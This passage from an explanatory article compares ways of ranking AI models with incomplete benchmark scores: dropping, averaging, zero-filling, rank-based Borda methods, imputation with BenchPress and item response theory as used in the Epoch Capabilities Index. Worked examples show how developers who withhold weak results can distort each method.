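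The models that remain are also unusual. A model is kept only if it has scores on many of the same benchmarks as the others, which favours famous models. This probably also favours models of similar age, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers often report results for newer models on different benchmarks from older ones.

### Dropping incomplete benchmarks

Dropping Hard keeps all three models in the comparison, but A and C now tie at 84.0, even though A would beat C by 22 points on Hard. The new figures are correct averages of Easy and Medium, whatever the reason results are missing, but the target was an average of all three benchmarks. Dropping a benchmark leaves the difference between two models' averages unchanged only if their difference on that benchmark equals their average difference on the rest.

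This rule also lets any developer remove a test from everyone's average by not reporting a score on it. If C's developer doesn't report a score on Hard, A gets no credit for the best result on the hardest test.

Dropping tests is easier to defend when the reason lies in the tests themselves. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), by the Hunyuan AI Data Team, trains a model to operate computer programs and evaluates it on ScienceBoard, a test of agents using scientific software. It leaves out all 26 tasks that use the proof-checking language Lean, because a public report had found faults in 13 of them, including false theorems. It runs every version of the model on the same 143 remaining tasks, so no version gains an advantage by skipping tasks that the others took. However, the result covers a narrower set of skills than the full ScienceBoard.

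### Averaging whatever scores exist

Averaging the available scores keeps every model and every published score, but it tends to favour models that took easier tests unless scores are missing completely at random. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), standard leaderboards rank AI agents by mean accuracy, possibly over different sets of tasks.

They also give developers an incentive to withhold results, because leaving out any score that is lower than the average of the others raises a model's average. Model A's developer could raise its average from 65.0 to 84.0 by withholding Hard, and to 95.0 by publishing only Easy.

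Averaging the remaining scores can produce strange rankings even when the gaps are random. Himmi and colleagues took the scores of ten systems on four groups of tasks from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark of language tasks, and removed 18 of the 40 scores at random. M7 was left with only one score, 92.6 on sentence retrieval, and came first on the plain average. M0 scored higher on sentence retrieval, with 93.7, but came third because its average also included a 76.3 on question answering, where no system scored higher.

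*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* measures how far the order given by such averages can differ from the true order of the systems. Besides the large grid of simulations described earlier, it simulates four scenarios in which the true order is known. The difficulty range in the table is the difference in difficulty between the hardest and easiest tests, on the same scale as the systems' abilities. The last column is the rank correlation between the simple averages and the true order.

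| Simulated scenario | Coverage | Difficulty range | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 |
| Clinical drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 |

In the cybersecurity scenario, one weak product faced only the three easiest kinds of attack, while the best product faced mostly hard ones. Ranking by simple averages moved the third-best product to first place and the second-best to fifth. The paper illustrates the cause with two systems. One has an ability of 2.0 and takes tests of difficulty 1.0, and the other has an ability of −0.5 and takes tests of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one point above the difficulty of its tests, so both average about 73% success even though their abilities differ by 2.5 points.

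In the large grid, the rank correlation fell as low as 0.24 when results were missing in a way that depended on difficulty. In that case, 70% of results were missing and the difficulty range was 5.0.

The drop from 1.000 to 0.809 doesn't show the separate effects of coverage and difficulty, because the four scenarios also differ in which systems skip which tests. The cybersecurity scenario has higher coverage than the one for self-driving cars but a much lower correlation. The data also come from an item response theory (IRT) model, which estimates ability and difficulty together. The paper recommends replacing averaging with IRT, and it acknowledges that the simulation suits IRT. This matters less for the finding about averages, which depends only on some tests being harder than others and on systems taking different ones.

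A bigger limitation for leaderboards is that the simulation drops results based on how hard the tests are. It doesn't include developers who hide bad results, as C's developer did. Bad scores mostly come from hard tests, so selective reporting would probably distort simple averages in a similar way, but the simulation doesn't measure by how much.

The paper suggests that simple averages are good enough when coverage is above 95% and tests are of similar difficulty. But high coverage alone gives little protection against a developer who chooses which results to leave out. Suppose a model averages 80 on 19 benchmarks and its developer withholds a score of 5 on the twentieth. The model's coverage is 95%, but its average is 3.75 points too high, which could easily be more than its lead over the next model.

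### Counting missing scores as zero

Zero-filling lowers a model's average by the missing score divided by the number of benchmarks. B loses 12/3, or 4.0 points, and C loses 5/3, or 1.7 points. The result is unbiased only if the missing scores would have been zero. If higher scores are better and none can be negative, developers can't improve a model's average by withholding a score. Publishing the 5 would raise C's average by 1.7 points.

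Zero-filling penalizes a model for every missing result, even when nobody is to blame. If evaluators had skipped Easy for A because it was too easy, A's average would fall from 65.0 to 33.3, and A would rank last despite being the best model.

A zero-filled average equals the available-case average multiplied by the share of benchmarks on which the model has a score. When coverage varies a lot, the ranking mostly reflects how many benchmarks each model has been tested on. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix of 133 benchmarks, a model with the minimum of 15 scores would average at most 11.3%, even if all 15 were perfect.

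Zero is not always a natural lowest score, either. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. Where lower scores are better, filling in zeros rewards missing results instead of penalizing them. If a benchmark measures how often a model helps with harmful requests, a zero means that it never does, so a developer who reports nothing gets a perfect score.

Counting a missing result as zero makes sense when an agent gets stuck and produces nothing, because its user would have nothing either. *AutoGUIWorld* counts every missing or non-numeric result as zero and keeps the total number of tasks fixed. This is unfair to an agent if the testing machine broke down, because the agent might have succeeded on a working machine. The final score does not show whether the agent or the machine failed.

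### Recording why a result is missing

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HandWorldBench*, keep such cases apart. They tested eleven video-generating models on 500 scenes of human or robotic hands handling objects, using 17 metrics. Their records distinguish six situations:

- The model took the test and scored zero. One model, Hand2World, got 0.000 on a metric for whether changes to an object last.
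- The model failed to produce something the test required. If a hand should be visible and the software can't find one in the generated video, the missing hand gets zero for its pose.
- The reference video lacks the evidence needed to judge the result.
- The test does not apply. A classifier trained on human hands has nothing to measure on a robotic hand.
- The people preparing the test have not yet decided whether it applies.
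- The evaluation software failed.

Wang and colleagues can then summarise the same records in two ways. The first compares models only on cases where all of them have valid results, which is listwise deletion applied to single scenes. The second counts missing results as zero where a test applies, records next to each zero why the result was missing, and leaves inapplicable cells empty. They require each summary to state which rule it uses and how many cases it covers. Their main table also counts applicable cases without a usable observation as zero.

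These records don't remove the need for judgement. The benchmark scores every model by the same rule, giving equal weight to six categories, one of which averages two metrics. One of those two, a memory metric, checks whether an object's details are still right when it reappears after being hidden. It applies to only 3 of the 108 scenes with simulated robotic hands. Wan2.1 got a perfect memory score on those three scenes and led across the 108 with an overall score of 49.85, ahead of JointControlVideo with 48.09. Without the memory metric, JointControlVideo would have led with about 48.3, and Wan2.1 would have scored about 44.2.

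### Replacing scores with ranks

Some evaluators average ranks because their metrics have incompatible scales. For this reason, *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, ranks the models on each metric and averages the ranks. The paper acknowledges that this can lose nuance. A beats B by 7 points on Easy and by 23 on Medium, but a ranking shows only that A won both.

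Gaps are awkward for ranks too, since a model that took no test has no place in the order. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which offers a way to show how uncertain ranks are, assumes that every model took every task. Himmi and colleagues designed a method for the case where some did not. It has four steps:

1. On each benchmark, put the models that have scores in order.
2. Consider every possible order of all the models, tested and untested, that keeps the tested ones in their known order. These are the compatible orderings, and the method treats them as equally likely.
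3. For each pair of models, record the share of compatible orderings in which the first beats the second. This gives a pairwise matrix for the benchmark. If both models have scores, the entry is 1 or 0 (or, here, a half for a tie). If neither has a score, it is a half.
4. Add up the matrices for all benchmarks, and rank the models by their total wins over all rivals. This is the Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate a point for every rival placed below it.

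Suppose B had taken Hard and scored 12, so that only C's score was missing. A beats B, and C could rank anywhere, which leaves three possible orderings: C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. C beats B in two of them and A in one, so its expected number of wins is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The table compares this with the result if C's developer published the score of 5.

| Model | Wins on Hard if C's score is published | Wins on Hard if C's score is withheld |
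|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

C would have come last, but skipping the test gives it as many wins as a model in the middle. A and B together lose the win that C gains, although their scores have not changed.

The same thing happens with any number of models. Listing all the compatible orderings soon becomes impossible, so Himmi and colleagues derive a formula that counts them. When simplified, it shows that if k models have scores, an untested model beats the one in place r in r/(k + 1) of the orderings. Across all its rivals, these shares average one half, so the untested model always ends up exactly in the middle. Its developer therefore gains by withholding a score only if that score would have put the model in the lower half.

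In the original example, neither B nor C has a score on Hard. Every order of the three models is compatible with A's 27, so each model averages one win, and A gets no credit for being the only one with a published result. Over all three benchmarks, A and C tie with 4 wins each and B has 1. If C's developer had published its score of 5 on Hard, A would have led C by 4.67 wins to 3.33.

In the XTREME example, the method improves on simple averages by ranking M0 first and moving M7, the system with one good score, down from first to fifth. Its weakness is that it ranks M5, which has no scores, sixth, ahead of M4, M8 and M9. M9 would have ranked higher with no scores than it does with its three poor ones.

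Himmi and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for each pair of models, which narrow as the number of comparisons grows. The half-width is √(−ln δ / (2z)), where z is the number of times the two models have been compared and δ sets the confidence level. With δ = 0.1 and three benchmarks, the half-width is 0.62, so even winning all three comparisons would not distinguish a model from one with an even chance of winning. That would take five straight wins. The intervals are more useful when models are compared on hundreds of individual test questions. They account for chance, but not for a developer choosing which comparisons to allow.

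### How well the rank method held up in experiments

Himmi and colleagues tested the method on results from four language benchmarks. They removed a random share of the scores and compared the rankings before and after, then did the same with simple averages. When 5% to 40% of scores were missing, the rank method's correlation with its own complete-data ranking was more than 0.10 higher than the equivalent correlation for simple averages. They got similar results on a larger collection of over 131 million scores for individual texts, where they removed all of a system's scores on a given task together.

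These experiments measure stability by comparing each method's ranking on incomplete data with its own ranking on the full data, so a method could score well while being consistently wrong. The two methods also produced very different rankings from the same incomplete data, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.36, and stability doesn't show which is more useful.

Part of the rank method's advantage may come from ignoring differences in scale rather than from how it handles missing results. One of the four benchmarks, GEM, measures things such as the length of a system's answers and the size of its vocabulary, as well as quality. A plain average of such numbers depends mostly on the largest ones, so it can change a lot when one of those is missing. In a separate simulation, Himmi and colleagues multiplied one task's scores by a constant, which disrupted the averages but did not change the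 ranks. A comparison with averages of standardised scores, which put every benchmark on a common scale first, would have been a harder test of the rank method.

All the gaps in these experiments were random, which suits a method that ranks untested models in the middle, because a randomly missing score is as likely to belong to a strong model as to a weak one. If a developer withholds a score because it was poor, that score more often belongs in the lower half, where a middle rank is better than the model would have earned.

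## Can missing scores be predicted from the scores that exist?

An analyst can estimate a missing score instead of counting it as zero, which statisticians call imputation. The simplest version fills each gap with the other models' average on the same benchmark. In the invented example, only A has a score on Hard, so B and C both get 27. B then averages 55.0 and C averages 65.0. These averages are still too high by 5.0 and 7.3 points, compared with 19.0 and 26.3 for the available-case averages.

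Column-mean imputation does better because it accounts for Hard's difficulty. However, it gives every untested model the same score, regardless of differences between models. The mean also depends on which models were tested, and the only published score on Hard belongs to the best model.

### Using a model's other scores

B scored below A on both Easy and Medium, so it would probably have scored below A on Hard too. The size of the gap is harder to predict, because B trailed by 7 points on Easy and 23 on Medium. Part of that difference comes from the percentage scale, on which strong models' scores bunch up near 100. The logit transform, ln(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s percent, stretches the scale near 0 and 100. In logits, B trails A by 0.95 on Easy and 0.99 on Medium. If B trailed by the average of those two gaps on Hard, it would score 12.3%, close to the 12% it would actually have scored.

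C matched A on both tests, so the same calculation gives C a 27 on Hard, where it really scored 5.

| How the analyst fills Hard | B on Hard | C on Hard | B's average | C's average | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 12 | 5 | 50.0 | 57.7 | A, C, B |
| Column mean | 27 | 27 | 55.0 | 65.0 | A and C tie, then B |
| Prediction from other scores | 12.3 | 27 | 50.1 | 65.0 | A and C tie, then B |

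Real predictions are rarely as close as the one for B. Prediction can still correct B's average because B's score on Hard is in line with its other scores. C's score is missing because it was poor, and we can't infer that from C's other scores.

Prediction also works only if the benchmarks are correlated. If models that did well on Easy and Medium were no better than others on Hard, B's two scores would not help predict its Hard score, and no guess would be better than the column mean.

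### One estimate or several

Once an analyst enters a predicted score such as 12.3 into the table, it looks just like a measured score. Anyone who then computes averages, margins or rankings from the table will ignore the prediction's uncertainty and be too confident in the result.

Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin also developed, avoids this by filling in the table several times, each time drawing the missing scores at random from the prediction model's range of plausible values. The analyst computes the quantity of interest in each completed table and averages the estimates. The variance of this average is W + (1 + 1/m)V, where m is the number of completed tables, W is the average variance within a table, and V is the variance between the tables' estimates.

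Suppose five draws for B's score on Hard are 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. B's averages are then 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, so the estimate is 50.0 and V is 2.5. If the target is accuracy on exactly these questions, W is zero and the total variance is 1.2 × 2.5 = 3.0, which gives a standard error of about 1.7. The analyst can also count how often B beats a rival across the completed tables.

Filling each gap with a single predicted score does little harm when few scores are missing. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on about 61,000 prompts and filled in the missing 4.29% of results this way. But in the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled, 77% of the cells are empty, so a completed table would be mostly predictions.

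Multiple imputation usually assumes that scores are missing at random. For C's missing Hard score, it would produce draws scattered around 27. Their spread would reflect how well Easy and Medium predict Hard, but not the chance that C's developer withheld the score because it was low.

### How BenchPress works

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used that matrix to build a predictor called BenchPress. It relies on matrix completion, a kind of imputation that assumes a few hidden factors (two in BenchPress) account for most of the scores.

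Predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more, so the analysis used two. In blocks of the matrix with no missing scores, two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation among models. These percentages are a little too high for small blocks. The block with 13 benchmarks, for example, has only six models, which can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain a good part of the variation even if the scores were random.

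The first factor tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The second factor separates types of tasks, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other.

BenchPress fills the matrix in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits. A few benchmarks, such as chess-style ratings, stay on their own scales.
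2. Standardise each benchmark, so that its known scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Fit a model with an overall level, an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark, and the two hidden factors.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn predictions back into ordinary scores.

In the third step, the prediction for model m on benchmark b is

x̂(m,b) = x̄ + (x̄(m) − x̄) + (x̄(b) − x̄) + p(m)·q(b)

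Here x̄ is the mean of all known standardised scores, x̄(m) is the mean for the model, and x̄(b) is the mean for the benchmark. The last term multiplies the two numbers that describe the model, p(m), by the corresponding two that describe the benchmark, q(b), and adds the products. With this term, the formula can predict, for example, a higher coding score than the model's general level suggests. Step 2 sets each benchmark's mean to zero, so the prediction doesn't account for the benchmark's difficulty until step 4.

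The program finds p and q by minimising

Σ [x(m,b) − x̂(m,b)]² + λ(Σ‖p(m)‖² + Σ‖q(b)‖²)

The first sum runs over known scores only. The second part penalises large factor values, with λ = 0.1, because a model with only 15 known scores could otherwise get extreme values that fit those scores but predict others badly. The program alternates between solving for p with q fixed and solving for q with p fixed. It does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.

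### How accurate the predictions are

The four headline results come from different experiments.

| Experiment | What BenchPress could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden scores | Half of each model's known scores | Median error 4.6 points |
| Five chosen benchmarks | The model's scores on those five, and all other models' scores | Median error 3.93 points |
| 27 new releases | Five random scores for the new model, and only models released before it | Median error 4.83 points |
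| Rankings | As in the hidden-scores experiment | 92.1% of pairs in the right order, if their true scores differ by at least 5 points |

The first is the cleanest test of accuracy. Filling gaps with column means, after the same logit transform, gave a median error of 10.0 points, about twice that of BenchPress. Some regression methods were about as accurate as BenchPress but left many cells blank because too few models had taken the same benchmarks.

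Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it didn't. With the names, it beat BenchPress, but it may have memorized some of the published scores.

The median error of 3.93 is optimistic for two reasons. The researchers chose the five benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) because they worked best on this same matrix. They also counted each model's known scores on those five as predictions with zero error. Up to 420 of the 2,604 test scores could be of this kind, so 3.93 could be as low as the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. The researchers warn against treating 3.93 as an estimate of the error for new models.

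The new-release experiment is more realistic, but it also counts the scores it reveals as predictions with zero error. This lowers the median error more as more scores are revealed. With ten revealed, the median error falls to 2.57 points. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so nearly half of its "predictions" are just the revealed scores, and its median error is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores and a median error of 5.7.

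The ranking result applies to pairs of models on a single benchmark, not to an overall leaderboard. Without the five-point margin, BenchPress got 83.8% of pairs right, compared with about half for guessing. It was less reliable at the top, where its predicted top 10% on a typical benchmark included 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested the method on other collections of scores. On an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points, so the method doesn't depend on one snapshot of the data.

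### A second predictor on similar data

In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called MatrixFormer on more than a million artificial matrices with gaps, then used it to fill gaps in real ones without further training. One of their tests used an earlier version of the BenchPress matrix, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and about a third of the cells containing scores.

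In a test of MatrixFormer, whole models were held out, and each one's missing scores were predicted from its available scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks. Error was measured as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses, in units of each benchmark's standard deviation. With 15 benchmarks selected, MatrixFormer's error was 0.91. A standard regression method had an error of 1.18, about as bad as predicting each benchmark's mean score.

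This gain over column means is smaller than BenchPress's. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, because a median isn't affected by how large the worst half of the errors are. The two predictors' results aren't directly comparable, though, because Saha and colleagues used BenchPress's data but did not run its prediction method.

Both methods did much better on MMLU, where the data covered 5,452 models with no missing scores. MatrixFormer's error was 0.29 and the regression's was 0.27. MMLU's 57 subjects are probably more alike than 49 separate benchmarks, which would make scores easier to predict, but a fuller table also gives any method more data to learn from. Neither method was best in every case, and the error depended more on the data than on the method.

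### Where predictions fail

The typical error was 4.6 points, but some models' errors were about 40 times as large as others'. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the causes, partly by deleting more data and checking whether predictions got worse.

Scores on a benchmark were harder to predict when they varied widely across models, when few models had taken the benchmark, or when no other benchmark had closely correlated scores. A model's scores were harder to predict when few of them were known, when no other model had a similar pattern of scores, or when the rest of the data came from much older models. Scores were also harder to predict for weak models and models without step-by-step reasoning. Removing every benchmark on the same topic as the one being predicted made no clear difference, so benchmarks with correlated scores help whatever their topic.

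Those correlations can be misleading. The matrix shows a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of gathering information online. Only five models, all among the strongest available, have scores on both. The researchers caution that with so few models, almost any two benchmarks would correlate.

New models stronger than any in the data are a particular problem, because they are the models people most want to know about. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a related difficulty with methods that predict a model's full score on a single benchmark from a few of its questions. When researchers fitted these methods on weaker models and tested them on the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging a random sample of questions. BenchPress's new-release experiment was an easier test, because many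 of the models it covered had close rivals already in the matrix.

BenchPress also gives an interval for each prediction. A small neural network first estimates the likely size of the error from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much data is available for the prediction. The program then uses past predictions to work out how far to widen these estimates so that the intervals cover 90% of the true scores. The intervals are about 27 points wide, or roughly 13.5 points either side of the prediction. The largest difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's nine benchmarks was 17 points. For many pairs of rival models, a predicted score is therefore too imprecise to show which is better.

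Some predictions are much more reliable than that. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions that the program rated most certain.

### Published scores are the wrong test for withheld ones

All the accuracy figures for BenchPress come from hiding published scores and trying to recover them. But a leaderboard would need predictions for scores that nobody published, and accuracy on those can be very different if developers withhold bad results.

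In the invented example, an analyst could test the prediction method on C by hiding its Medium score and predicting it from Easy, then doing the reverse. C matches A on both, so the measured error would be zero, but the prediction for C's Hard score would be off by 22 points.

The intervals have the same weakness, because a 90% interval covers 90% of missing scores only if those scores resemble the published ones used to set its width. Selective reporting also biases the predictions themselves. If developers publish only good results on Hard, the benchmark's average looks too high, which raises the predicted score of every model not tested on it.

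To estimate roughly how much withholding low scores could matter, suppose BenchPress's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points, as its median error and intervals imply. If developers withheld every score below its prediction, the missing scores would average 5 to 7 points lower than predicted. If they withheld only scores more than one standard deviation below, the gap would average 10 to 13 points. Testing the predictions on published scores might not reveal either problem.

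Averaging over many benchmarks reduces ordinary prediction errors because they partly cancel. If the errors were independent, their average over 30 filled-in scores would shrink to between 1 and 2 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the errors from withheld bad scores, because those are all in the same direction.

Saha and colleagues tested nine methods of predicting missing values on 42 small general datasets, rather than on benchmark scores. In one test they hid values at random, and in another they chose which to hide based on the values themselves. Every method's error was more than twice as large in the second test. MatrixFormer's rose from 0.86 to 1.95, even though its training had included values hidden this way. The increase is probably exaggerated, because the researchers divided each error by the spread of the hidden values, which is smaller when those values are mostly high or mostly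 low.

*N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) notes that two standard matrix-completion methods have proven guarantees when data are missing completely at random but can fail when gaps depend on observed values or hidden causes. The paper's own results were mixed. SoftImpute, one of the two methods, performed well on film ratings, even though people rate popular films far more often than obscure ones.

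Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, that developers' own scores may be too optimistic, and that BenchPress extrapolates from the public record instead of predicting what a controlled retest would find. They do not discuss scores that developers withheld because they were bad. Extrapolating from the public record is good enough for their stated purpose of helping people decide whether a test is worth running.

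BenchPress was also tested on results from HELM, a Stanford project that runs benchmarks itself, so developers have much less influence over which scores appear. The median error was 2.9 points, against 4.1 for filling each gap with the benchmark's median. Prediction therefore doesn't depend on developers selecting which scores to publish. But HELM's scores can't be used to measure how far a score that a developer chose to hide would fall below its prediction.

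An evaluator could measure this shortfall by running the benchmarks that developers left out and comparing the real scores with the predictions. Without those runs, statistical corrections for withheld scores have to assume something about the size of the shortfall.

### Planning tests and noticing omissions

Prediction is most useful to people who can still run the missing benchmarks. A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model could run a few cheap benchmarks on each and save the expensive ones for the most promising versions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five low-cost benchmarks gave a median error of 4.55 points, only slightly worse than their best five, though this figure is optimistic for the same reasons. An evaluator with a limited budget could run the benchmarks with the widest prediction intervals and skip those whose scores can already be predicted precisely from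 other scores.

Prediction can also reveal surprising omissions. C's predicted score of 27 would tie for the best published result on Hard, so its developer would have had good reason to publish such a score. Its absence suggests that the developer either never ran the test or got a worse result. A reader of a real announcement could list the missing benchmarks on which the model was predicted to score well and ask the developer about those first, though there may well be an innocent explanation.

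Filling a public leaderboard with predictions is riskier, because developers would gain by withholding any score that came out below its prediction. Withholding would raise C's average from 57.7 to 65.0, though that is less than the 84.0 it gets from averaging only the available scores.

A predicted score also can't show that a model is safe. BenchPress uses two hidden factors, so it can represent a model that is generally weak, or one that is better at coding than at searching the web. It has almost no way to represent a strong model with one unexpected failure, which is often what a safety test is meant to find. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly say that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails. Half of the benchmarks in their matrix have a correlation of at least 0.97 with some other benchmark. A suite of safety tests has the weakest closest match of any benchmark, a correlation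 of 0.62 with a coding test.

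## How does item response theory compare models that took different tests?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty together, on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who sat different exams, because a plain average would favour whoever got the easier exam. In AI, the test-takers are AI models and the tests are benchmarks or their individual tasks.

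A common version predicts each score with this formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher. The slope sets how sharply scores change as capability passes difficulty.

In the invented example, suppose every slope is 1. The logit transform from the last section reverses σ, so each published score, in logits, is the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The formula doesn't say where the scale starts, so we can set Medium's difficulty to 0 and work out the rest:

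1. On Medium, A and C scored 73, which is about 1 in logits, and B scored 50, which is 0. A and C therefore have a capability of 1, and B has a capability of 0.
2. On Easy, A scored 95, which is about 3 in logits, so Easy's difficulty is about −2. B's 88 gives the same answer.
3. On Hard, A scored 27, which is about −1 in logits, so Hard's difficulty is about 2.
4. B's predicted score on Hard is σ(0 − 2), or 12%. C's is σ(1 − 2), or 27%.

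Real software estimates all these numbers at once, because real scores never agree this neatly.

| Model | Capability | Hard, published or predicted | Hard, true | Estimated mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 27 | 27 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 12 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| C | 1 | 27 | 5 | 65.0 | 57.7 |

B trails A by about one unit on both shared tests, so IRT correctly predicts that it will trail by one unit on Hard too. C matches A on both shared tests, so IRT predicts that it will also match A on Hard, but this prediction is off by 22 points. If C's developer had published its score of 5 on Hard and the difficulties had stayed the same, C's estimated capability would have been about 0.5, which correctly places it between A and B.

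Under IRT, a model therefore gains no advantage from taking easy tests, but its developer can still benefit from hiding a disappointing result, as with the predictors in the last section.

### What the slope adds

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates slopes with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models with capabilities near its difficulty, but it gives little information about models far above or below it.

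B's predicted score on Hard in the example depends on fixing the slopes at 1. A is the only model with a score on Hard, and one score can't determine both a difficulty and a slope. If Hard's slope were 2, A's score of 27 would imply a difficulty of 1.5, and B's predicted score would be 5. If the slope were 0.5, the difficulty would be 3 and the prediction would be 18. Slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2 all fit the published scores equally well.

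Slopes often matter less for rankings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, fitted one IRT model with a separate slope for each question and another with one slope shared by all questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99.

When each task has its own slope, the results can surprise readers, because two models with the same accuracy can get different capability estimates if they fail on tasks with different slopes, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. With a common slope, models that took the same equally weighted tasks rank exactly by how many they solved.

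### Why IRT can ignore gaps that are missing at random

The usual way to fit an IRT model is to choose the capabilities and difficulties that make the published scores most probable. The analyst multiplies together the probabilities of the filled cells and enters nothing for the empty ones. Strictly, the calculation should also include the probability of the pattern of gaps. If O is everything on record, U is the unseen scores and R is the pattern, the probability of what the analyst sees is

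∫ P(O, U) × P(R | O, U) dU

The integral sums over all the values the unseen scores could have had. Capabilities and difficulties appear only in the first factor, as long as the process that determines which scores are missing has separate parameters. If the scores are missing at random (MAR), the second factor is P(R | O), which doesn't depend on the unseen scores and can move outside the integral. The integral then equals P(O), the probability of the published scores. P(R | O) is the same for every choice of capabilities and difficulties, so leaving it out doesn't change which choice fits best.

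For B this works because its developer withdrew it before Hard existed, so the missing score carries no information about how B would have done. C's score is missing because it was low, at 5. The second factor is larger when the unseen score is lower, so it has to stay inside the integral. An analyst who leaves it out assumes that a 27 on Hard is as likely to go unpublished as a 5.

Gaps in test results can be systematic and still harmless, as in adaptive exams. A computer picks each question based on the student's earlier answers, so strong and weak students see very different questions. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) covers adaptive tests along with skipped questions, time limits and questions that students choose themselves. Gaps in an adaptive test are MAR because they depend only on answers that the computer has recorded. A laboratory that runs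 Hard only on models scoring above 60 on Medium creates the same kind of gap.

Missing scores are less safe to ignore when evaluators choose tests using information outside the table. If they run the hardest tests only on models they have heard are strong, the choice of tests is evidence about capability. The analyst then needs to include whatever explains the choice, such as the model's release date or its results on private tests.

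Comparison is hardest when test-takers choose their own questions. Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, studied exams in which students pick some of the questions. Except in extraordinary circumstances, standard IRT is valid for these exams only if, after accounting for the students' recorded answers, their choices are unrelated both to their ability and to how they would have answered the questions they skipped. Bradlow and Thomas concluded that common IRT models "do not resolve the difficult problems posed by choice-based data". C's developer had more of an advantage than those students because it chose after seeing the score.

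Withheld scores also affect the estimates for other models. Suppose several developers publish their scores on Hard only when they are unusually good. IRT will then estimate that Hard is easier than it is, and A's score of 27 will look like a poor result. A's estimated capability will fall even though its developer published all its scores.

Some IRT models add a second equation to predict which scores are missing, but this equation requires assumptions about why developers withhold results. Current AI indices don't include it.

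### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. They fitted the formula above to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. About 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had scores.

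Ho and colleagues used least squares, which chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and published scores, and added a small penalty on extreme values. The fit left the scale undetermined, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. They therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

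Exam boards usually apply IRT to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues applied it to each benchmark's overall score, because many benchmarks have no public question-level results. This lets the index cover more benchmarks, but it makes the results depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. For example, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles the weight of its questions.

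The formula is also an approximation. Guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above 0%, and errors in a benchmark's answers can keep a perfect model below 100%. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour either shape.

The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics, which gives each capability and difficulty a range of plausible values instead of one best value. According to Epoch AI, the index uses a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, to model how scores vary around the predicted value μ. The standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b describes how noisy the benchmark is. If σ_b is 0.1, scores vary by about 10 points around a prediction of 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%.

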